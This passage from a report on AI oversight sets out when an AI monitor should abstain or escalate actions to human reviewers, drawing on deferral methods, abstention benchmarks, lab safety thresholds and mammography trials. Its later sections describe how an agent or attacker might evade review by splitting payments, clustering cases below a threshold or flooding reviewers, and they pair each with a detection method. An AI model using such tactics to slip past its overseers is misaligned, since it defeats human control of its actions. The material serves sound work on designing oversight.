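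These models are old, but the method works with any judge. Its guarantee covers agreement with most people, who can be wrong, and only on new cases that resemble the 500 in the sample. It also holds only on average across cases. Suppose a judge is right in 99 percent of 80 easy cases and 60 percent of 20 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 91 percent, so it can answer all 100 cases and still meet a 90 percent target. Under Chow's rule with a rejection penalty of 0.2, it should reject the 20 hard cases, because each has a 40 percent chance of error. An overseer responsible for single cases should therefore base the threshold on the penalties for errors and rejections where it can.

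### Learning to defer

Chow's rule uses a fixed penalty for rejection, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. *Learning to defer* methods train a model to predict when a particular reviewer would do better than the model. The training data include the right answers and the reviewer's past answers.

Suppose a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.1. The overseer is 70 percent sure of its verdicts on two cases, one about computer code and one about a contract, so deciding either case itself has an expected loss of 0.3. The reviewer is a programmer who is right about 95 percent of code cases and 60 percent of contract cases. Deferring the code case has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.1, or 0.15, so the overseer should defer it. Deferring the contract case has an expected loss of 0.4 + 0.1, or 0.5, so the overseer should decide it. Under Chow's rule, the overseer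 would treat both cases the same way because it is equally sure of them.

The method's disadvantage is that it needs many cases that the reviewer has already judged and whose right answers are known. If the reviewer changes, the overseer may need retraining.

### Whether AI models abstain when they should

All of these methods rely on the model's confidence falling when it can't know the answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others left out an essential fact. For example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

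Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often models abstained when they should have, counting it as abstention if a model asked for the missing fact or pointed out the problem. Rates ranged from nearly 100 percent on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on medical cases with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science. Some models expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but often failed to abstain.

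Those results come from models such as GPT-4o and o1, and newer models are better at abstaining when they lack knowledge. AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives zero for abstaining. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test was new, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13 out of 100. By September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored the equivalent of 57 on the public questions, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The question sets differ, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable.

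The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent, but LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third lowest, at 8 percent. A model can get a low rate by abstaining on nearly everything, so an overseer needs a good coverage figure as well. A model that knows more may also abstain less. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

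Missing information is still a problem. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) examined answers to questions that didn't make clear whom or what they were about. Only 6 percent of these answers stated an assumption or said that something was missing, and 52 percent were wrong. Across all the questions, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64 percent versus 40 percent), but 75 percent of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt, so an overseer that escalated only hedged answers would miss most of the mistakes.

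### Scores that reward guessing

One explanation for these results is how developers score their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing on these tests can raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who tune a model to do well on them teach it to guess.

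Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30. The second guesses and gets 6 of them right, so it scores 76 and looks better, although it also gives 24 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it has to be. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance q of being right then expects to score

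q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − t. At a required confidence of 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper says 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The model that guesses now scores 76 − 72, or 4, and the one that abstains still scores 70.

The penalty for a wrong answer should reflect how bad that mistake would be in the overseer's job. In the file-and-payment example, allowing a harmful action is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, so a wrong "harmless" should lose 100 points. An overseer trained with a penalty of 1 would call an action harmless when it was just 51 percent confident.

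Kalai and colleagues argue that the new scoring should go into the main tests that developers compete on, because a few extra tests for hallucination would have little influence. They did not train a model this way, so we don't yet know whether the change would improve abstention. Their scoring also treats all wrong answers alike, but some of an overseer's mistakes can do far more harm than others.

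### Choosing a default

Whenever an overseer abstains, a default determines what happens to the action, so the default deserves as much thought as the overseer's verdicts.

| Default | Works best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Wrongly allowing an action is much worse than wrongly blocking it | Useful or urgent work stops |
| Allow | Harm is small or easy to undo | Attackers gain by confusing the overseer |
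| Keep the earlier verdict | The first judge was careful, or reversals are costly | Early mistakes survive |
| Assume danger and add safeguards | The action can go ahead in a safer form | Temporary precautions become permanent |

Whether to block or allow the cases on which the overseer abstains depends on their average chance of harm. If that chance is 3 percent in the example above, the average loss per case is 3 units from allowing them and 0.97 from blocking them. But stopping isn't always safer, because an AI agent that stops halfway through updating a database can leave the records in a worse state than if it had finished.

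Cricket has a rule, called *umpire's call*, for keeping the original decision. A batter can be out if the ball hits their leg when it would otherwise have hit the stumps, the three posts behind them. If a team disputes the umpire's decision, a ball-tracking system predicts where the ball would have gone. When the system predicts that less than half of the ball would have hit the stumps, the original decision stands, whether it was "out" or "not out".

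The rule stops small tracking errors from overturning decisions, and it keeps whatever the umpire saw that the system missed. But it also means that two identical balls can lead to opposite results. The rule would make less sense for an AI overseer whose first verdict was a quick guess by a cheaper model.

AI companies combine several defaults. OpenAI, for example, runs a monitor that can pause an AI agent when its behaviour looks unauthorised. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), people using ChatGPT or the company's coding tool Codex may then have to review the action. When software connects to the model directly, there may be nobody to ask, and the task stops.

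When a filter detects a risky request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the conversation can fall back to an older model, so the user can continue with a model that is less able to help with an attack. However, Anthropic found that the older models behaved slightly worse on several measures, so the fallback also carries some safety risk.

### AI models near a danger threshold

AI companies face the same choice when they can't tell whether a new model has dangerous abilities. Anthropic's policy in 2025 set thresholds for such abilities and required stronger protections for any model that had reached one, or that the company had not yet established was far enough below one.

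In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without knowing whether the model required them. Anthropic was concerned that the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous model had been clearly below the ASL-3 threshold, but Opus 4 did much better on the relevant tests, and Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. The protections included filters that block help with such weapons and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold.

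By the cost–loss rule, this precaution could be worthwhile even if Opus 4 was quite unlikely to be dangerous, because it might prevent a catastrophe and its only downsides were some extra computing and wrongly blocked questions. The protections also gave the company an option between a normal release and no release, so a small error in the test results mattered less.

The uncertainty lasted much longer than a single release. In a February 2026 revision of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

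In September 2026, Anthropic was still "conservatively" treating its models as able to help people with basic scientific training make known weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. The first score was only 0.01 above that threshold, but little depended on it because the protections were already in place.

A higher threshold covers help with *new* chemical or biological weapons. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below it but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 but again restricted access to some biology research abilities.

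OpenAI had a similar case in August 2026, but resolved it faster. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company tightened its security and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. On September 1, less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. This time the precaution had protected against a real danger, though it also delayed parts of the model's development and release.

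The two cases differ in how quickly more evidence could settle them. Experts could watch Astra break into a test system, but nobody can safely test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon from start to finish. Where better evidence is unlikely soon, "assume danger" is in effect a permanent policy, and the company should judge its downsides on that basis.

"Cannot rule out" is also a vague standard. It could describe a 2 percent or a 40 percent chance, which might justify very different precautions. It will apply to more models as they outgrow the available tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

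Treating a model as dangerous does not show that it is. Anthropic acknowledged that its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. Announcing a precaution also does not guarantee that it covers every use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026.

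A company can also escalate its own judgment to outsiders. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. An outside review is most useful before a release, while it can still change the decision.

### The case against escalating every close call

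Escalating too many cases can do more harm than escalating none, so escalating whenever the overseer has doubts may not be safest. Suppose the overseer in the first example checks 10,000 actions a day. Of these, 9,500 have a 0.01 percent chance of harm, 400 have a 2 percent chance and 100 have a 50 percent chance. The reviewer is right 90 percent of the time and has the final say.

| Policy | Expected cost per day |
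|---|---|
| Never escalate | 537 |
| Escalate everything | 3,584 |
| Escalate the 2% and 50% cases | 819 |
| Escalate only the 2% cases | 344 |

Sending the reviewer every doubtful case leads to greater total losses than having no reviewer, because the reviewer lets through some of the 50 percent cases that the overseer would have blocked. The overseer could prevent this by blocking those cases whatever the reviewer said, but then reviewing them would waste 20 units a day.

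Reviewers also have limited time. A review by this reviewer saves 0.59 units when the chance of harm is 1 percent, 0.37 units at 3 percent and 0.05 units at 6 percent. If the band contains more cases than the reviewer can handle, the overseer should send the cases where review saves the most and decide the rest itself.

A toss-up, such as a choice between two summaries of similar quality, isn't worth reviewing. The action with a 1 percent chance of harm is more like the referee's call, because one of the possible verdicts is wrong and a good reviewer can find out which.

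Escalation helps only if the reviewer knows something the overseer doesn't or can use the evidence better. For the loan applicant with an income of about $41,000, asking for a bank statement would be more useful than asking a second judge to read the same documents. If cases are close because the rule is vague, as with Florida's dented punch cards, escalating the rule once is better than escalating every case it affects.

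Some of the burden also falls on people who rely on the system. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic accepted a wider margin for Fable 5.1, so its filters block some harmless requests. These burdens belong in B, the loss from blocking a harmless action, and in R, the cost of review. If the company leaves them out, the overseer will interrupt people too often.

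Finally, escalating only close calls leaves the overseer's confident mistakes undetected, like the unanimous errors of Kohli's panel. The reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of confident verdicts, on the same principle as a risk-limiting audit. The sample also shows whether the overseer's probabilities are accurate enough to use for deciding which cases to escalate.

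## What happens to escalated cases

Judging escalation by a reviewer's overall accuracy can greatly overstate how much it helps, because escalated cases are harder than average. Suppose a reviewer is right in 98 percent of easy cases and 68 percent of hard ones. If one case in ten is hard, the reviewer's overall accuracy is 95 percent, but if an overseer escalates only the hard cases, the reviewer is right in 68 percent of them. In the file-and-payment example, lowering the reviewer's accuracy from 95 to 68 percent narrows the review band from 0.26–13 percent to 0.76–1.5 percent.

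Some of the best evidence on real reviewers comes from breast screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every scan and *recall* a woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, tested whether an AI risk score could decide which scans need two readers. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the scans at each score. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read nearly every scan without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the cancers found and the workload. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval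 cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added two years of follow-up:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

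Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened with 44 percent fewer readings. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) also reports a 12 percent reduction in interval cancers, but this result is less certain because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 percent more, so the AI group narrowly passed. It had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening or never have caused symptoms.

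The trial compared two whole systems, so it doesn't show how often the second radiologist was right when the first was unsure. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk scores and, on the riskier scans, marks on suspicious areas. This help may account for much of the improvement. The two readings also weren't independent, because the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

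MASAI escalated scans based on their risk score, not on how uncertain the software's result was. But when the disease is rare, high-risk scans and uncertain ones overlap. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that was also true in MASAI, only about 6 percent of the women with that score had a cancer that screening found. Since missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall, many of those scans were probably close cases.

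### Learning when clinicians do better

CoDoC, a system developed mainly by Google researchers, applies learning to defer in medical imaging. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which uses only the diagnostic AI's confidence score. It defers to clinicians at the scores where they did better than the AI on past cases, which need not be in the middle of the range.

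They tested CoDoC on breast scans from 25,856 British women, deferring to the usual double reading. The share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 96.1 to 96.9 percent, while the share of cancers found stayed about the same. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per scan. (The paper's summary puts the drop in false alarms at 25 percent, but these rates imply about 20.)

The researchers also tested five commercial AI systems that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Deferral reduced false alarms for three of them but didn't improve the two most accurate, which did much better than the radiologists. Even when the researchers let CoDoC learn from the test cases themselves, deferral could barely improve those two. An overseer that is much more accurate than its reviewers should decide every case itself, even when unsure, unless it can find a better-informed reviewer.

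CoDoC is more informative about close cases than MASAI because it compares the AI with clinicians at the same level of AI confidence. But it was a simulation based on verdicts that clinicians had already given on an ordinary mix of scans. Clinicians might do better or worse if they read only the deferred scans.

### What arbitrators did with the AI's alarms

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) gave people cases that an AI system had helped to select. They took past scans from two British screening centres and replaced the second reader's verdict with the AI's. Pairs of readers then settled the cases that each centre's rules sent to arbitration. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every recall. Records covering 39 months showed which women had cancer.

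The pairs overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, or 74 percent. They also overruled 93 alarms for women who did have cancer. Only 13 of those cancers had been found at the original screening, and the other 80 were found later. In 36 of the 84 cases with a known tumour location, the AI's marks missed the tumour, so even its correct alarms weren't always raised for the right reason.

Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 34 percent of the cancers that doctors found at the next screening, three years later. After arbitration, only 8 percent were still marked for recall, close to the 5.5 percent for two human readers. Arbitration therefore removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early.

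The percentages imply that, across the whole AI group, arbitration cleared about 3,900 healthy women and missed about 120 cancers, avoiding about 33 false alarms for each cancer it missed. If recall would have found all of those cancers, arbitration was worthwhile only if missing a cancer is less than 33 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. That limit would be higher if further tests would have missed some of the cancers.

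### How often reviewers improve an answer

Reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked first readings by an AI or a colleague. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked one group of doctors to diagnose written cases and then revise their answers after seeing those of GPT-4, an older AI model. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 percent of a sample, before and after receiving AI advice.

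| Change | Assessments | For the better | For the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists revised a first reading | 1,760 | 213 | 68 |
| Doctors revised their own diagnosis or next steps | 146 | 52 | 12 |
| Pathology experts revised their own estimate | 560 | 29 | 38 |

The radiologists corrected 48 percent of the wrong first readings and overturned 5 percent of the right ones, which raised accuracy from 75 to 83 percent. Their sample had far more cancers than ordinary screening, so the overall gain could differ in practice. For the pathology experts, the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good.

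Some people resist wrong AI advice better than others. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 percent of cases, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets at the US Military Academy. But the cadets' training did not seem to make them more willing to follow correct advice. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people with favourable views of AI corrected fewer of its mistakes. Sceptics more often changed correct answers but were still more accurate overall.

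Professionals may do better than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people relying too much on AI and four that didn't. The evidence of overreliance was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, perhaps because many other participants had little reason to check carefully.

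### Seeing the AI's verdict first

Asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation makes them less likely to rely on it too much, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). That doesn't always make them more accurate. Everett and colleagues found that doctors scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's answer first and 82 percent when they saw it second, a difference that could easily be chance. Doctors without AI scored 75 percent. Those who saw the AI's answer first did score significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

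The AI alone scored 87 percent, so following it was usually a good idea. But an overseer escalates the cases on which the AI is least reliable, and deferring to the AI on those cases could lower accuracy.

The AI's answers also depended on whether it had seen the doctor's diagnoses first. In a sample of 58 cases, its answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen them, and 3 percent when it hadn't. An AI reviewer that reads the first verdict before giving its own may therefore add little independent evidence.

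Reviewers can decide first and still benefit from the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists read each scan before seeing any alert. If they called a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted them to look again. They accepted 1,077 of 2,233 such alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Detection was about 18 percent higher with AI support, but the radiologists chose when to use the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

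Hiding the first reader's verdict from the second reader is different from hiding whether an AI or a person gave it. Sossavi and colleagues reported that second readers had a correction rate of 19.1 percent when they knew which it was and 13.6 percent when they didn't.

### How much reviewer time a band needs

Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 cases a day and escalates 5 percent of them. If each of the 500 reviews takes four minutes, the reviews take about 33 hours a day, which requires six people reviewing for six hours each. If the overseer widens the band until it escalates 10 percent, the reviews take 67 hours and require twelve people. Without the extra people, the reviewers have to work twice as fast, or 500 cases go unreviewed each day. After five days, the backlog would be 2,500 cases, which is another five days' work.

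Faster reviews allow a wider band, but the loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain. Suppose the first 500 cases have a 2 percent chance of harm, the next 500 have a 5 percent chance, and halving the review time lowers accuracy from 90 to 80 percent. The table uses the losses from the file-and-payment example, but halves the cost of a review when it takes half as long. Savings are relative to blocking every case.

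| Policy | Reviewer-hours per day | Units saved per day |
|---|---|---|
| 500 cases, four minutes each | 33 | 241 |
| 1,000 cases, four minutes each | 67 | 319 |
| 1,000 cases, two minutes each | 33 | −28 |

Doubling the band and the staff adds 78 units of savings. Doubling the band without adding staff makes review worse than blocking everything.

Real reviewers may lose more or less accuracy when they hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make experts abandon right answers more often, but their errors were larger. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI sent 1,345 extra cases to senior readers, who handled about 90 percent of them at least as fast as a routine scan. They found 11 cancers. A stricter setting would have sent only 896 of those cases, including 10 of the cancers, so the other 449 reviews found one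 cancer.

Other escalated cases take much longer than average. Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Using AI as the second reader saved 45,602 readings in their study but added 1,834 arbitrations. On that assumption, the extra arbitrations used up about a fifth of the time saved.

Delays begin before reviewers reach full capacity, because cases don't arrive evenly. Take one reviewer whose cases arrive at random and need four minutes on average, with wide variation. If the reviewer is busy for a share b of the time, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

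4 · b / (1 − b) minutes.

The wait is 16 minutes when reviewers are busy 80 percent of the time, 76 minutes at 95 percent and 6.6 hours at 99 percent. A team that must review urgent actions therefore needs some idle time.

### Failures and how to detect them

An escalation system can stop working while its reviewers still close every case. Its records can give some warning:

| Failure | Sign in the records | Check |
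|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamping | Reviewers nearly always agree with the first verdict, even on hard cases, and finish very quickly | Add cases with known answers, and hide some first verdicts |
| Backlog | More cases arrive than leave, and the oldest keeps getting older | Limit the queue and apply a default to the overflow |
| Shared blind spot | Agreement is high, but harm appears later | Track outcomes, and use reviewers with different information |
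| Avoiding the band | Many cases score just outside it | Review random unescalated cases |
| Flooding the band | Escalations from one source surge, and few are harmful | Limit how much reviewer time each source can use |

Reviewers who agree with most first verdicts may be rubber-stamping them, or the verdicts may be right. Cases with known answers can show which. Reviewing ten of these a day would take 40 minutes. If the first verdict is wrong in half of them, 20 working days provide 100 chances to catch a mistake, enough to measure a catch rate of about 80 percent to within 8 percentage points. The first verdict should be right in the other half, so that reviewers can't do well by rejecting everything.

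Hiding the first verdict from reviewers in a random sample of real cases shows how much it influences them. If they agree with it 97 percent of the time when they see it and 80 percent when they don't, seeing it is changing many of their answers. A review form that needs one click to approve and a written explanation to reject may also encourage approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

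A backlog can go unnoticed if reviewers spend less time on each case, because the queue stays short while the reviews get worse. To check for this, the company can give reviewers extra time on a random sample of the cases with known answers. If they do much better on those than on the other cases with known answers, the normal pace is too fast.

Cases with known answers can't reveal a mistake that nobody has recognised. In breast screening, interval cancers provide a later check. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 women with interval cancers and found no visible sign of cancer in 69 percent. Another person reading the same scans would probably have missed those cancers too, but a different kind of test might have found some. Similarly,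 models that make the same errors are poor at reviewing each other's work.

If a company reviews payments above $1,000, a person or AI agent could avoid the delay by splitting a $5,000 payment into six smaller ones. The overseer should therefore assess related actions together. A pile-up of cases just below the threshold is also a warning sign. If 200 cases usually fall on each side, a change to 300 below and 100 above needs an explanation.

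The overseer can also vary the threshold at random within a narrow range, so nobody knows exactly where it is. This does little harm, because reviewing a case near the right threshold is about as good as not reviewing it.

Reviewing unescalated cases at random makes it riskier to try to avoid escalation. If reviewers check 1 percent of these cases and someone gets 100 harmful actions past the overseer, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will be reviewed. In the 10,000-case example, checking 100 of the 9,500 unescalated cases a day takes about 7 hours. A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time will judge about 10 of every 100 harmless cases to be harmful, so someone needs to confirm each finding of harm.

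These checks also find honest mistakes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that only 45 percent of interval cancers had the top AI score, so most would not have been in the group that received two readings in MASAI. A newer version of the software gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening, but not to more of the interval cancers.

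*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-assistance payments. When the AI flagged only 60 percent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it when they also did ordinary reviews. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, these figures rose only to 21 and 27, because there were some kinds of error it could not detect.

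Small samples can miss rare failures. In the German study, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans that the AI had tagged as normal. A random sample of 900 of those scans would have had only an 11 percent chance of including at least one of the cancers.

**Flooding.** An attacker can exhaust the reviewers by sending many borderline but harmless cases, then hide a harmful one among them. This works best if the overseer allows any case the reviewers don't get to. Giving each source its own queue, with a limit, stops one source from using up the review time for all the others. If a source exceeds its limit, the overseer can block or delay its remaining cases while the reviewers continue with those from other sources.
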